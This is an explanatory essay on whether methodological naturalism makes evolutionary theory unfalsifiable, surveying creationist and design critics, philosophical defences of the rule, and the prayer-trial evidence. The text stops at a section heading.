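# Does methodological naturalism make evolution unfalsifiable? Improbable results and the limits of natural explanation

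## What is the charge that naturalism makes evolution unfalsifiable?

Evolution is descent with modification from common ancestors, by natural selection, genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene variant is) and other natural processes. Almost all biologists accept it. Since the early 1970s, critics, most of them Christian writers in the United States, have argued that biologists would have to accept it whatever the fossil and genetic evidence showed. The critics attribute this to methodological naturalism, the rule that scientific explanations appeal only to natural causes. They reason that if the rule excludes every account of life that involves a creator or designer, evolution is accepted by default.

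The biochemist Fazale Rana made the charge in Reasons to Believe's *Q&A* (2016). He had posted on social media that methodological naturalism's hold on science made evolution unfalsifiable, and an atheist had replied with the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne's list of observations that would refute evolution. Rana conceded that evolution, like every scientific theory, is falsifiable in principle, but argued that it is not falsifiable in practice because scientists rule out design and creation before they look at any evidence. Chemical and biological evolution are then the only candidates left, he wrote, and so are "true by default, regardless of the evidence at hand". He thought that one prediction had already failed, because evolutionary trees conflict with one another, and that biologists had explained the failure away.

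The philosopher and theologian William Lane Craig made a milder version of the charge in an August 2025 lecture, Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on the Origin of Life and Evolution of Biological Complexity*. He argued that if only natural hypotheses may enter the "pool of live explanatory options", then the neo-Darwinian theory of mutation and natural selection was, at least until relatively recently, "basically the only game in town". He said it remained the best natural account "no matter how improbable it might seem", because no other came close.

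Craig was asking how a theologian, who is not bound by methodological naturalism, should fit the Bible and the evidence together, not whether biologists should infer design. He also granted that natural rivals had failed to match the theory's explanatory power, scope and plausibility, so by his account it did beat some competition, though not much. "Best natural explanation" is a much weaker claim than Rana's "true by default", and the charge needs an argument that leads from the first to the second.

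### Earlier versions

Norman Macbeth, a lawyer (Kirkus Reviews, 1971), accepted in *Darwin Retried* (1971) that evolution had happened but found no evidence that natural selection could explain it. He claimed that biologists kept the theory because it did better than its competitors, and he called this the best-in-field fallacy: "Being best-in-field means nothing if the field is made up of fumblers." *Fallacy of the Best-in-Field Fallacy* (2011), a post on the palaeontology blog Fossils and Other Living Things that collects these passages, questions whether this is a fallacy, since scientists always work with the best option they can think of and revise it when a better one arrives. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected to Macbeth's courtroom standard, under which the faintest doubt about Darwinism acquits its opponents and no scientific conclusion would survive.

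Macbeth also complained that if biologists exclude a Watchmaker at the beginning, nobody should be surprised when no Watchmaker appears at the end. The philosophers Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman quote this remark in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*.

Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, made his case to biology teachers in Gish (1973), *Creation, Evolution, and the Historical Evidence*. He wrote that "the theory is so plastic that it is capable of explaining anything". He suspected that biologists accepted it mainly out of "philosophic bias", and he objected that they refused to consider special creation at all. In support, he quoted Watson, who wrote in 1929 that biologists accept evolution, without logically coherent proof, because "the only alternative, special creation, is clearly incredible". Gish conceded that creation is unfalsifiable too.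 He wanted schools to teach both as models and let students compare them with the fossils.

Phillip Johnson, a Berkeley law professor, came closest to a full argument. He later became a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, whose members hold that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. In *Evolution as Dogma*, published in First Things in October 1990, he responded to a brief that the US National Academy of Sciences had submitted to the Supreme Court. The brief said that "creation-science" lacks the most basic characteristic of science, reliance on natural explanations, and that its proponents' merely negative arguments against evolution were contrary to scientific method. As Johnson read it, the Academy was identifying science with naturalism and also disqualifying purely negative argument, which protects a theory with modest support until a better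 natural theory appears. He concluded that if creation is excluded a priori, "Darwinism cannot lose". He compared the ban on negative argument to a judge telling a defendant that he may establish his innocence only by producing someone else to charge.

The historian of biology William Provine answered in the same magazine that Johnson had caricatured the evidence, as if the case for evolution rested on colour changes in a population of moths. Darwin knew nothing of the moths' genetics, and had persuaded himself and many others with fossils and the geographical distribution of species. Johnson held to his view in *A Reply to My Critics*, writing that natural selection wins "because nobody has another theory that meets the philosophical requirements".

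### What Lewontin and Todd wrote

Critics often support the charge with two remarks by scientists. The better known is from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's review of Carl Sagan's book *The Demon-Haunted World*, published in The New York Review of Books on 9 January 1997. Lewontin wrote that scientists begin with "a commitment to materialism" and then build methods and concepts that yield material explanations, however counter-intuitive. He called this commitment absolute, "for we cannot allow a Divine Foot in the door". He was disagreeing with Sagan, who held that scientists reject demons and spirits because their method has kept producing good explanations without them.

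Lewontin's reason, which quotations of the passage sometimes omit, was that anyone who appeals to an omnipotent deity allows that the regularities of nature may break at any moment. Replying to letters in The New York Review of Books, he defined materialism as the claim that all physical events form "a closed world of causation". That is close to metaphysical naturalism, the claim that only the natural world exists, and it goes well beyond a rule about scientific explanations. Johnson's *The Unraveling of Scientific Materialism* starts from the review, and Bylica and Sagan's *God, Design, and Naturalism* (2008) quotes all but the opening sentence of the paragraph to show that some scientists think their method has metaphysical roots. The passage does show that Lewontin thought so. But he was writing about science in general, in a review that discusses the broken promises of cancer research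 more than the evidence for evolution, and he was disagreeing with another prominent scientist.

The other remark comes from Scott Todd, of the biology department at Kansas State University. He wrote to *Nature* in September 1999, after the Kansas Board of Education had dropped the requirement to teach evolution. Todd asked for better teaching of evolution, with open discussion of the theory's weaknesses. He also wanted teachers to make clear that science has not disproved God, since it cannot consider God. "Even if all the data point to an intelligent designer", he continued, science excludes the hypothesis because it is not naturalistic. He then added that individual scientists are free to believe in a reality beyond nature.

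Jones (1999), in *Re: view from Kansas on that evolution debate*, copied the letter to a mailing list two days after it appeared and predicted that the statement would help the intelligent design movement. Christian Observer (2025) still prints the sentence, by itself, beneath the claim that evolutionists want to define science incorrectly. In the full letter, Todd was trying to reassure religious readers, and he never suggested that the data do point to a designer. But the critics have not misquoted him, and he did hold that no data could bring design into science.

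### The argument in three premises

None of these writers sets the charge out step by step. A reconstruction from what they share would run as follows:

1. Scientists consider only natural explanations.
2. Evolution is the only natural explanation of life's history.
3. Scientists always accept the best explanation that their rules permit.

Therefore no result, however improbable on evolution, can dislodge evolution.

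Suppose biologists found a result to which evolution gives a probability of one in a trillion. If they are not allowed to credit a designer, have no other natural theory, and are not allowed to leave the question open, they must keep evolution. They would have to keep it even if the probability were a thousand times smaller. This reasoning is valid, but it needs all three premises.

If non-natural explanations were allowed, evolution would no longer benefit from being the only natural one. A design hypothesis that gave the strange result a higher probability could then be considered, and might turn out to be the better explanation.

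The conclusion also does not follow if evolution can have natural rivals. *Fossils and Other Living Things* recounts how William DiMichele, the Smithsonian's curator of fossil plants, uses Macbeth's fallacy, choosing among explanations a, b and c when the correct answer is d, as a caution in his own work on ancient climates. DiMichele's d is an ordinary natural cause that nobody has thought of yet. Critics of evolution seldom allow for such a cause. Rana wrote that if evolution fell, the only alternative would be intelligent design or creationism, and Summit Ministries' *The Scientific Evidence for Creation* likewise insists that either creation or evolution must be true. Johnson was more careful, since on his account a theory is immune only until a better natural theory replaces it. To show that no result could ever dislodge evolution, one would have to show that it is the only possible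 natural explanation, which is much harder than showing that it is the only one available today.

The charge also assumes that scientists must always accept some explanation. If they may answer "we do not know", a sufficiently improbable result could lead them to reject evolution even without a rival theory. Johnson saw this and asked why biologists do not simply admit that some steps in life's history may be mysteries beyond our comprehension. He answered that the admission would open the door to creationism. That is a claim about biologists' motives, and the argument needs it or something like it. *Evolution & ID Dialogues*, from bethinking, goes further: once scientists exclude design, the mere possibility of some evolutionary explanation becomes "the only scientific game in town", so they need not even have a worked-out explanation to accept.

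The word "accept" is also ambiguous. Someone can accept a theory as the best natural explanation available and still think it quite likely to be false. Craig's version requires only this kind of acceptance, but Rana's "true by default" requires treating the theory as true. Johnson connected the two by attributing to his opponents what he called scientism, the doctrine that people gain knowledge only through the methods of the natural sciences. Under that doctrine, the best natural explanation can be treated as true because no other source of knowledge could correct it. A biologist who rejects scientism has no reason to conclude that a theory is true because it is the best natural explanation.

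### What the terms cover

Rana and Craig both distinguish methodological from metaphysical naturalism, and the argument needs only the methodological kind. A biologist can look only for natural causes in research and still believe in God. But Rana calls the two kinds "functionally equivalent" because scientists at work must proceed as if God did not exist. Boudry and colleagues distinguish two forms of methodological naturalism. Intrinsic naturalism treats the restriction to natural causes as part of what science is, while provisional naturalism treats it as a policy that is justified by past success and that evidence could overturn. Todd's "even if all the data" makes sense only on the intrinsic view.

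The word "evolution" is more ambiguous. Gish used it for a "molecules-to-man" theory, Rana groups chemical with biological evolution, and Johnson has life developing "from nonliving matter". Natural selection works only on things that already copy themselves and pass on their differences, so it cannot explain how the first of them arose. The origin of life, meaning the formation of the first self-replicating system from non-living matter, is a separate problem with its own evidence. Whale fossils are evidence about whether whales descend from land mammals, not about how the first cell formed, and ignorance about the first cell is no reason to doubt the ancestry of whales. In the second premise, "life's history" therefore means what happened after life began.

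Even within that history, common descent and natural selection are different claims. Living things could share ancestors even if natural selection had done little to shape them, which is roughly what Macbeth believed. Darwin himself accepted that species had evolved before he worked out a mechanism, as a writer in The New York Review of Books points out. Johnson complained, with some justice, that biologists use the word "evolution" for both guppies changing their breeding habits and the whole history of life, and slide from one to the other. Critics also shift between meanings, and this affects the second premise. Summit Ministries quotes the biologist Douglas Futuyma as saying that creation and evolution exhaust the possibilities, because organisms either appeared fully developed or came from earlier species "by some process of modification". Defined that broadly, evolution has hardly any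 natural rivals, because nearly every natural history of life would count as a version of it. But this lack of rivals protects only the bare idea of descent. Natural selection, genetic drift and any other proposed mechanism still have to compete with one another, and a result can count against one and in favour of another without any reference to a designer.

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it, given stated background assumptions. The philosopher of science Michael Ruse gives the example of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which a planet travelling in squares would have shown to be wrong. The laws are falsifiable because they rule out such an orbit, even though nobody has seen one.

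### Three complaints that critics run together

Christianity Today's *A Response* (1991) summed up Johnson's thesis as the claim that Darwinism is "an untestable expression of dogmatic naturalism". The phrase combines complaints about the theory, the people who hold it and the rules of science, and each complaint calls for different evidence.

An untestable theory is compatible with every possible observation, which is what Gish meant by calling evolution "plastic". We can check this charge by working out what evolution predicts and whether anything could contradict it. Later in the same article, Gish himself derived predictions from evolution about the fossils that should lie below the Cambrian rocks, which hold the earliest large variety of animals, and declared the known facts "in clear contradiction" to them. His two claims cannot both be true, because no fact could contradict a theory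 that fits every possible observation. Rana avoids this inconsistency by granting that evolution is falsifiable in principle, but he thereby gives up the charge that it is untestable.

Rana suspects that biologists who list observations that would refute evolution would not abandon it if those observations were made. Gish suggests something similar when he talks of philosophic bias. One could test this suspicion by looking at how biologists have behaved when results went against them, but no finding about their behavior would make the theory unfalsifiable, because dogmatism is a fault in people. Kepler's laws would be false if a planet moved in a square orbit, even if an astronomer who saw it stubbornly kept believing them.

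The complaint about the rules is that scientists refuse to consider any rival to evolution, and this is the complaint that the three premises spell out. It could be correct even if evolution is incompatible with many possible observations and every biologist is open-minded, because open-minded people who follow a bad rule will still reach the answer it allows. It is also the only complaint that relies on methodological naturalism, so its strength depends on scientists' reasons for following that rule.

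## Why does science look only for natural causes?

Two religious philosophers gave methodological naturalism its name. Edgar Brightman, a theist, used the phrase in 1937, and Paul de Vries, an evangelical Christian, took it up in the 1980s, most prominently in a 1986 article. According to Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman, in *Grist to the Mill of Anti-evolutionism*, de Vries argued that if the natural sciences keep to natural causes, "other sources of truth will become more defensible". He wanted to limit what science could claim and leave room for religion, whereas critics of evolution see the rule as a way of shutting God out. The practice is much older than the phrase. Greek philosophers looked for natural causes of mysterious events, and so did Christian scholars from the Middle Ages onward.

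Philosophers disagree about why scientists should look only for natural causes. In *Methodological Naturalism, Analyzed*, Donahue (2024) sorts their answers into versions, starting with two that Boudry and colleagues distinguished. On the intrinsic version, scientists ignore supernatural theories because they have no means of evaluating them. Donahue compares these theories to the idea that you are a brain in a vat and a mad scientist is deceiving you. On the provisional version, scientists could evaluate supernatural theories but no longer spend time on them.

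Donahue then divides the intrinsic version in two. Unrestricted naturalism adds the claim that natural science is the only way to learn about the natural world. Donahue defends restricted naturalism, which omits that claim. On this view, science deals only in natural causes, but people have to find out by trying which parts of nature it can explain. They may study the rest by other means, such as philosophy.

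The charge that methodological naturalism makes evolution unfalsifiable has as its first premise that scientists consider only natural explanations. This is roughly true on every version of methodological naturalism, but evidence could make scientists drop the restriction only on the provisional version.

The intrinsic version is also held by defenders of evolution. Boudry and colleagues describe it as the official position of the National Academy of Sciences and of the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution. In a 1998 booklet, the Academy states that science "is precluded from making statements about supernatural forces". In their earlier paper, Boudry and colleagues examine five arguments for this version and reject them all, although they also think intelligent design has no scientific merit.

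### The definition of science and the Dover ruling

The simplest argument is that science deals with natural causes by definition. Michael Ruse wrote in 1982 that science "by definition deals only with the natural, the repeatable", and American courts have reasoned similarly. *In Defense of Methodological Naturalism* (McDonald and Tro, 2009) lists the requirements that Judge William Overton used in *McLean v. Arkansas*, a 1981 case about teaching "creation science". A scientific enterprise had to be guided by natural law and explain things by reference to it, and its claims had to be testable and open to revision.

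The best-known ruling is *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. In October 2004, the Dover school board voted 6–3 to make students aware of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of other theories, including intelligent design. Parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III ruled against the board. He held that keeping to natural explanations is part of science "by definition and by convention".

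The judge also found that design advocates relied on a false choice, in which any evidence against evolution counts as evidence for design, and that scientists had refuted their attacks on evolution. The Panda's Thumb's *What the Dover Case Says* (2005) summarises his reasons for limiting science to natural causes: the demands of epistemology, the superior results of looking for natural causes, and the worry that once people credit an untestable supernatural force, they have no reason to keep looking. The appeal to results fits the provisional version of the rule better than the intrinsic one, because bad results could then discredit the rule.

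A definition alone cannot settle the matter. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a critic of the rule, objected that nobody could settle a serious dispute about what science is by appealing to a definition. Ruse agreed that this would be too easy a victory, but said he was only describing how people use the word "science". How people use the word gives no reason to think that a supernatural explanation is false, or that nobody could have evidence for it. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober, whom Donahue cites, remarked that if people can support claims about God with evidence, it does not matter whether they call the work "science" or "shmience". Fishman (2007), in *Can Science Test Supernatural Worldviews*, argues that people can support such claims with evidence, and that the reasoning behind the Dover ruling is therefore questionable. The ruling could still be right about intelligent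 design, since Jones's other two grounds do not depend on the definition.

### Laws, effort and procedure

The philosopher Robert Pennock, who testified at Dover, has a better argument. Scientists find regularities and generalise them into laws, and a supernatural power is by definition one that can break them. Pennock wrote that controlled experiments would be impossible unless scientists assumed that no such power interferes, and Lewontin had the same worry.

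Boudry and colleagues answer that supernatural interference might be limited. Suppose trials showed that prayer heals the sick, but only if the Catholic Church has sanctioned the prayer and a priest has baptised the patient. That would change how everyone understands the world, but chemists could carry on as before. If a meddling creator disrupted everything, science would be useless whatever rule scientists followed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane said that he designed experiments on the assumption that "no god, angel, or devil" would interfere. He justified the assumption by his success with it, so the justification is provisional.

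The philosopher of physics Hans Halvorson gives probably the best defence of the intrinsic version in *Why methodological naturalism?* (2014). He proposes that science aims to bring many different phenomena together under "general schemata", meaning laws and mathematical models. Theists believe that God acts freely and is not subject to natural laws. If so, no law could connect God's actions to mass, charge or anything else in a theory, so even theists should expect good theories to leave God out, as a building's blueprint leaves out the architect.

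He uses this against intelligent design, whose advocates say that certain complex structures must have an intelligent cause. If that "must" expresses a law of nature, the cause is subject to natural law and is therefore a created thing, not the creator.

This defence works best in physics. Donahue, following the philosopher Paul Draper, points out that historical sciences also explain particular past events, such as how the continents reached their present positions. Researchers judge these explanations by their simplicity, their fit with background knowledge and how well they account for the facts, and it is not obvious that only natural explanations can meet those standards. Halvorson concedes that his argument does not apply to a science with other aims, and he would be content to restrict it to mathematical physics. His account partly fits evolutionary biology, because biologists unify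 many facts under common descent and natural selection. But whether whales descend from land mammals is a question about the past, and an answer could be true without fitting any general scheme.

A third argument, which goes back to Francis Bacon, is that supernatural explanations stop inquiry. Pennock wrote that they would make the scientist's task "just too easy", whereas banning them pushes researchers to look further. This is good advice, but an easy explanation can still be correct. Boudry and colleagues note that treating dreams as incoherent brain activity takes less effort than a Freudian interpretation and is much closer to the truth. Plantinga made the same point about the claim that God directly created life. It may stop science, but that does not make it false. Plumbers look for ordinary causes of blocked drains because such causes have always turned up, not because a supernatural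 explanation would be lazy.

The philosopher Barbara Forrest argues in *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) that one reason science looks only for natural causes is that nobody has a method for knowing the supernatural, so scientists cannot use it to explain anything. She thinks that if evidence for some supposedly supernatural thing did turn up, it would only show that the thing had been natural all along.

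But on that definition, the rule no longer excludes intelligent design, because a designer who built the tail of a bacterium would have left observable traces and so would count as natural.

Forrest also treats the success of naturalistic science as a reason to accept metaphysical naturalism. But that success is evidence only if naturalistic science could have failed, and on her account no supernatural explanation could ever have succeeded. The philosopher Robert Larmer, who opposes methodological naturalism, made a similar complaint in Mind Matters' *Episode 285 Robert Larmer Episode 3* (2024), saying that metaphysical naturalists who adopt the rule have "guaranteed that there's nothing that can challenge their hypothesis". Larmer disagrees with Boudry and colleagues about most things, but they agree that nobody can rule out supernatural explanations in advance and then cite their failure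 as a discovery.

### Can anyone test a claim about God?

The last of the five arguments is that nobody can test supernatural claims. Eugenie Scott, then head of the National Center for Science Education, wrote that an omnipotent creator's actions are "compatible with any and all observations of the natural world". The philosopher Martin Mahner adds that "God did it" explains nothing because it would explain any event. He also objects that it explains familiar things by something we understand far less.

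Scott is right about some claims. In the nineteenth century Philip Gosse proposed that God had created a young Earth with false evidence of great age, and no observation could refute this. But this is a defect of Gosse's particular hypothesis, and people can make untestable claims about natural things too.

Sober distinguished purely supernatural claims from mixed ones. "Angels sing praises before God's throne" is purely supernatural, since nothing in the observable world would differ if it were false. A mixed claim also describes how the supernatural affects the physical world, so people can check its consequences. The claim that God made the Earth a few thousand years ago is mixed, and the evidence that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old counts heavily against it.

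Donahue adds that evidence could support a supernatural claim even if the claim made no definite prediction. If a man who lost his legs as a child prayed one night and watched them grow back, he could reasonably conclude that some divine being had answered him, even if he had no idea what that being was like. People who accepted one such explanation would not have to accept the next, just as courts that allow the insanity defence still ask each defendant for evidence.

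The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne concludes in *Can science test the supernatural* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) that the Academy and the Dover court were wrong, and that science has repeatedly tested the supernatural. Sober is more cautious. His letter to Coyne, published in *Elliott Sober responds to my challenge* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), says that the claim to have strong scientific evidence against God is correct "for some concepts of God, but not for others". He adds that evolutionary theory can be true without being causally complete, because it gives probabilities and leaves open whether hidden factors, perhaps even supernatural ones, lie behind individual events. Evolution therefore competes with separate creation, but not with every belief about God's part in life's history.

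Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006) tested a mixed claim in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, which followed 1,802 patients having heart-bypass surgery at six US hospitals. They randomly assigned 604 to receive prayer and 597 to receive none, and told both groups only that strangers might or might not pray for them. The other 601 received prayer and knew that they would. For 14 days, beginning the night before surgery, two Catholic groups and one Protestant group prayed for each patient assigned to receive prayer. Knowing only a first name and an initial, they asked for "a quick, healthy recovery and no complications". The nurses who checked the medical records did not know which group each patient was in.

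The researchers expected about half of the patients to have complications without prayer, and had hoped that prayer would lower the rate to 40%, or to 30% among those who knew about it. Within 30 days, complications occurred in 52% of the patients who were prayed for without knowing it and 51% of those who were not prayed for, a difference well within what chance would produce. Among the patients who knew they were being prayed for, the rate was 59%. Dusek told the Harvard Gazette (2006) that the team had found raised adrenaline in these patients, and that knowing about the prayers might have stressed them. The researchers also wrote that the higher rate may have been due to chance.

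The result counts against the claim that this kind of prayer lowers the complication rate by around ten percentage points. But at least 95% of the patients in each group expected friends, relatives or fellow worshippers to pray for them, so the trial tested only the effect of extra prayer. Benson and colleagues wrote that their study could not show whether God exists or answers prayers. Even if the result had been positive, researchers would have had to rule out errors and unknown natural influences before crediting God.

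Even so, the trial is hard to reconcile with the view that scientists cannot examine supernatural claims at all. Two of four earlier trials with heart patients had reported benefits from prayer. Benson and colleagues list criticisms of how those trials randomised patients, analysed data and chose outcome measures. Reviewers look for the same faults in drug trials.

Donahue thinks part of the intrinsic version is still correct. To count an event as evidence for God, we have to assume that God would be likely to cause it, and no experiment can establish what God is inclined to do. Design hypotheses face the same problem when their advocates try to draw predictions from them. Supernatural explanations also lack detail about how things happen. If a boy knocks a glass off a counter to see what will happen, we can explain the event by his curiosity and also describe the nerves and muscles that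 moved his arm. Nobody can give a comparable account of how God parted the Red Sea. Donahue considers these good reasons to call most explanations that appeal to God philosophical rather than scientific. He does not think they make such explanations false or unreasonable, and he would judge unusual cases one by one.

### Would the rule hide the truth?

If a supernatural cause did shape life's history, scientists who consider only natural causes would miss it. Philosophers call this the truth-seeking objection, and it is the main reason critics give for dropping the rule. Plantinga applied it to evolution, writing that common descent may well be the best hypothesis that conforms to methodological naturalism, but that we want to know "what the best hypothesis is overall". Craig's remark about the "pool of live explanatory options" raises the same difficulty, because nobody can pick the true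 explanation if the pool excludes it. The design theorist William Dembski gives the example of atoms that turn out to carry the label "Made by God", in which case it would be foolish to require scientists to keep looking for a natural explanation of the label.

Dembski called the rule a straitjacket, and so does Larmer (2019), in *The Many Inadequate Justifications of Methodological Naturalism*. The biochemist Michael Behe, another design theorist, complained that science "is not a game in which arbitrary rules are used" (quoted in Smith, 2017). Although he is an atheist, the philosopher Bradley Monton also objected, arguing that if scientists committed to the rule permanently, science would aim for the best naturalistic theories rather than true ones. Larmer (2003), in *Is Methodological Naturalism Question-Begging?*, accepts that scientists may look for natural causes and objects only to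 the insistence that they may never posit any other kind.

Halvorson replies with a story about early farming. A forager complains that planting crops will restrict the tribe to corn and wheat, when foragers can eat whatever they find. The complaint is true, but farming, unlike foraging, produces food reliably. Similarly, scientists give up some truths in return for a systematic way of finding others. This is a good answer to the demand that science discover everything, but it does not support unrestricted naturalism, because a farmer who grows only wheat has no reason to say that wheat is the only food.

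Donahue concludes, following the philosopher Erkki Kojonen, that the objection works only against unrestricted naturalism. If God did create the first living cell, nobody could ever learn this under unrestricted naturalism. Under restricted naturalism, scientists could not learn it as scientists, but they could notice that natural explanations kept failing, and philosophers could then consider other explanations. Larmer doubts that scientists would be so humble, and expects them to settle on the least bad natural explanation. Donahue answers that they may always say they do not know, and that the best explanation available still has to be good enough to believe. Donahue's answer is logically correct, but Larmer is predicting how scientists would behave, and only the record of how they treat unexplained results could settle that.

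Provisional naturalism escapes the objection more easily, because a provisional naturalist could change the rule if strong evidence of design turned up. Darwin gave an example when he told the botanist Asa Gray that he would believe in design if he saw an angel come down to teach us good, and was convinced he was not mad because other people saw it too. Boudry and colleagues imagine finding the text of Genesis encoded in human DNA, which would be at least as good evidence as Dembski's labelled atoms.

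### How good is the track record?

The provisional version is based on the history of science. Isaac Newton could not explain why the planets all orbit the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, and he credited God with the arrangement. Pierre-Simon Laplace later proposed that the Sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud, which would produce that pattern naturally. Newton also suspected that the planets' pull on one another would gradually disturb their orbits until God had to correct them, but Laplace and other mathematicians found that these disturbances largely correct themselves.

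McDonald and Tro cite this case and two others. Vitalists held that an immaterial force separates living from non-living things, until a physical understanding of organisms displaced their theory in the mid-nineteenth century. Geologists seriously tried to explain the rocks by the flood in Genesis, and gave up because the evidence did not fit.

Boudry and colleagues compare supernatural explanations to perpetual-motion machines. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer consider proposals for such machines. Nobody had yet worked out the laws of thermodynamics, which the machines would break, but inventors had failed so often that reviewing more designs was a waste of time. The Academy did not have to define perpetual motion as unscientific, and a working machine would have overturned its policy.

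Darwin's replacement of special creation is the usual fourth case. In the *Origin of Species*, he argued that useless organs and the geographical distribution of species were "inexplicable on the ordinary view of the independent creation of each species". Boudry and colleagues point out that these arguments make sense only if creation is a real alternative, so a strict defender of the intrinsic version would have to call large parts of the *Origin* unscientific. Biologists compared evolution with creation and preferred evolution before anyone had coined the phrase "methodological naturalism", so evolution did not prevail because a rule had excluded supernatural explanations.

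Defenders of evolution would be arguing in a circle, though, if they used Darwin's success to justify the rule and then used the rule to protect his theory. They have to justify the rule with the other cases and support evolution with its own evidence.

Critics also question whether the past success of natural explanations applies to every field. Kojonen argues that success in some fields gives much less reason to expect success in very different ones. The philosopher Stephen Dilley considers four fields different: the origin of the universe, the fine-tuning of its laws for life, the origin of life, and the mind. Donahue agrees about the universe and consciousness, but thinks past success is a better guide in fields such as palaeontology.

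By this reasoning, we can confidently expect natural explanations for the later history of life, because biologists, geologists and chemists have been finding them for similar things for two centuries. That record supports less confidence about the origin of life. The defeat of vitalism showed that organisms run on ordinary chemistry, which is some reason to expect a chemical origin, but knowing how cells work doesn't tell us how the first one formed.

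Halvorson raises a different objection, that the way people use the word "natural" may rig the record. Suppose I believe that all philosophy professors are intelligent, and when one scores 90 on an IQ test, I conclude that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence. I have protected my belief only by changing what it means. Scientists may do something similar when they call a thing natural as soon as it appears in a successful theory. The neutrino in Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory had neither mass nor extension, and an eighteenth-century scientist would hardly have called it natural.

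A precise definition of "natural" is hard to find. If it means whatever current physics describes, scientists could never discover anything new. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody yet knows what the rule permits. "Located in space and time" may not work either, because some physicists think space and time emerge from something more basic. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh, quoted in Renovatio, gave up on the word and called "naturalism" "an empty term of approbation".

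"Natural" has no watertight definition, but Donahue replies that knowledge and goodness don't either, and that clear examples are enough. Atoms, galaxies and polar bears are natural, while gods, demons and ghosts are not. Boudry and colleagues define the supernatural as whatever has its basis beyond "the spatiotemporal realm of impersonal matter and energy". By either standard the neutrino was always natural because, though strange, it was not a person with purposes. Newton's appeal to God failed because a better explanation replaced it, and nobody had to redefine "natural" for that to happen. Because the term is vague, the rule does exclude less than critics often suppose. It gives no reason to reject a designer who was part of nature, and design advocates sometimes decline to say that their designer was God.

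### What each version means for the charge

Critics would get nearly everything they want from the first premise if science adopted unrestricted naturalism, because no evidence could bring a creator into science and nothing outside science could correct the mistake of wrongly excluding one. If scientists held this view and had no better grounds for evolution, Plantinga would be right that evolution is the best hypothesis only from an artificial standpoint. But the five arguments do not fully establish even the simpler intrinsic version, and none proves that science is the only source of knowledge about nature.

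Under restricted naturalism, the first premise is true of science but much less useful to the critics. If natural explanations failed throughout some part of life's history, the right conclusion would be that science cannot explain that part, not that the leading natural theory is correct. Restricted naturalists, however, cannot argue that evolution is true merely because it is the best scientific theory. They must also claim that life's history is the sort of thing science can explain. Darwin's evidence and biology's record since then support that claim.

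Under provisional naturalism, the premise is false if it means that scientists can never consider non-natural causes. On this view, scientists stopped considering design after they looked at the evidence, so Rana is wrong to complain that they rule it out beforehand.

A milder version of his complaint is still reasonable, because a policy of ignoring a kind of hypothesis makes evidence for it harder to notice. An inventor with a working perpetual-motion machine could have left it running outside the Paris academy until somebody paid attention. But someone who believes that God intervened hundreds of millions of years ago cannot repeat the event. They have to interest biologists in traces that biologists have good reason to expect natural causes to explain.

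## What does science do with results it cannot explain?

Larmer expects scientists who cannot find a good natural explanation to settle for the least bad one. If he is right, scientists always accept the best explanation their rules permit, which is the third premise of the charge. Three scholars at the University of St Andrews debated much the same point in 2017 and 2018, though about miracles rather than evolution.

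### Must a naturalist explain everything?

In *Should a Christian adopt methodological naturalism?*, the theologian Andrew Torrance (2017) argued that no Christian should. He was worried about events that Christians already believe to be miracles. Kathryn Applegate, a Christian who defends methodological naturalism, had called miracles "the blind spot of science". Torrance objected that the rule "requires the Christian scientist to offer naturalistic explanations" even for these events, and that those explanations would be wrong. He still did not want scientists to say "God did it" whenever a result puzzled them. Even if somebody rose from the dead today, he wrote, a Christian scientist ought to look for a natural explanation, unless God somehow made it clear to the whole Church that this was a miracle.

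This is the third premise applied to miracles, and John Perry and Sarah Lane Ritchie rejected it. In a passage that Torrance quotes in his 2018 reply, they advised a scientist who meets an extraordinary event to "record it as an anomaly" (a result that accepted theory does not explain), put any preliminary conclusion into testable form, "and await more data". They thought that scientists could never identify a miracle by observation, and so would have no grounds for announcing one. But they thought a scientist could say "I don't know yet" without having to invent a natural cause.

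Other defenders of the rule had said the same. Torrance quotes Robert O'Connor, who wrote in 1997 that scientists need not believe that every phenomenon has a complete natural explanation "(or indeed any)", and that they need only explain things in natural terms as far as they can.

In his reply, Torrance agreed with Perry and Ritchie about nearly all anomalies, and granted that a naturalist can say "I don't know yet" or even "we cannot explain this phenomenon". He made an exception for a few events he called The Miracles, such as the creation of the world from nothing, the Incarnation, the Resurrection and the Ascension. He thought it was wrong to describe these as "not yet explained", because they are blind spots, which cannot have a natural explanation, and a methodological naturalist has no way of saying so. In his view, continuing to look for a natural cause of the Resurrection would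 mean pretending that God had not acted.

Torrance is right that "we have not explained this" and "nobody could ever explain this" are different claims. Establishing the second by research would require ruling out every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of. Torrance does not claim to have done this. He says the judgement requires theology, and that a scientist should not identify a miracle in any other case. None of the four events he names is a step in the evolution of life, although in 2017 he had also mentioned the emergence of creatures who bear God's image.

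The two sides disagree about the Resurrection but agree that methodological naturalism lets scientists leave a result unexplained. The rule limits what may count as a scientific explanation but does not require anyone to produce one. The third premise therefore does not follow from the first, and critics need separate evidence of how scientists behave to support it.

### Accepting a result without an explanation

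When scientists say they accept a strange result, they may mean that the instruments gave that reading, that the reading reflects a real effect, or that they know what caused the effect. They can be sure of the reading but doubt the effect, or be sure of the effect without knowing its cause.

Spontaneous remission of cancer, in which a malignant tumour shrinks or disappears without any treatment that could account for it, is real but still largely unexplained. Estimates of its frequency range from about one in 60,000 to one in 100,000 cancer cases. In several patients, researchers have found signs that an infection set off an immune response, but they have no general explanation. Doctors publish these cases anyway. An oncologist following methodological naturalism could not write in a medical journal that God had cured the patient, but would not have to write that the immune system had done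 it.

### Why scientists look for a mistake first

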